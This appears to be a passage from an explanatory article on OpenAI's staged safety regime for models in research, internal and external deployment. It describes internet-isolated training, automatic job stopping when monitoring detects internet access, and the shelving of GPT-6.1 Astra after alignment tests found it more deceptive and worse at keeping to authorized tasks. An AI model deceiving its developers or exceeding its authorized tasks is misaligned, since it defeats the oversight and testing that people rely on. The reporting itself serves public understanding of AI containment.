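|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated test environments | Containment |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | People outside OpenAI | Protection against misuse and against the model's own harmful behavior at scale |

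An OpenAI model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before its release. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

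The stages are more useful than release labels because they depend on who has access. ChatGPT's original "research preview" would belong in the third stage because outsiders could use it. The weakness is that OpenAI still conducts its own reviews and decides what counts as passing.

OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold a model back. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters) says that in September 2026 the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

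OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra's October release, although it could have kept the date by calling the model a research preview and warning users about deception. This is some evidence that the company doesn't use labels to lower its standards, but one decision made under intense scrutiny doesn't prove that it would always do the same.
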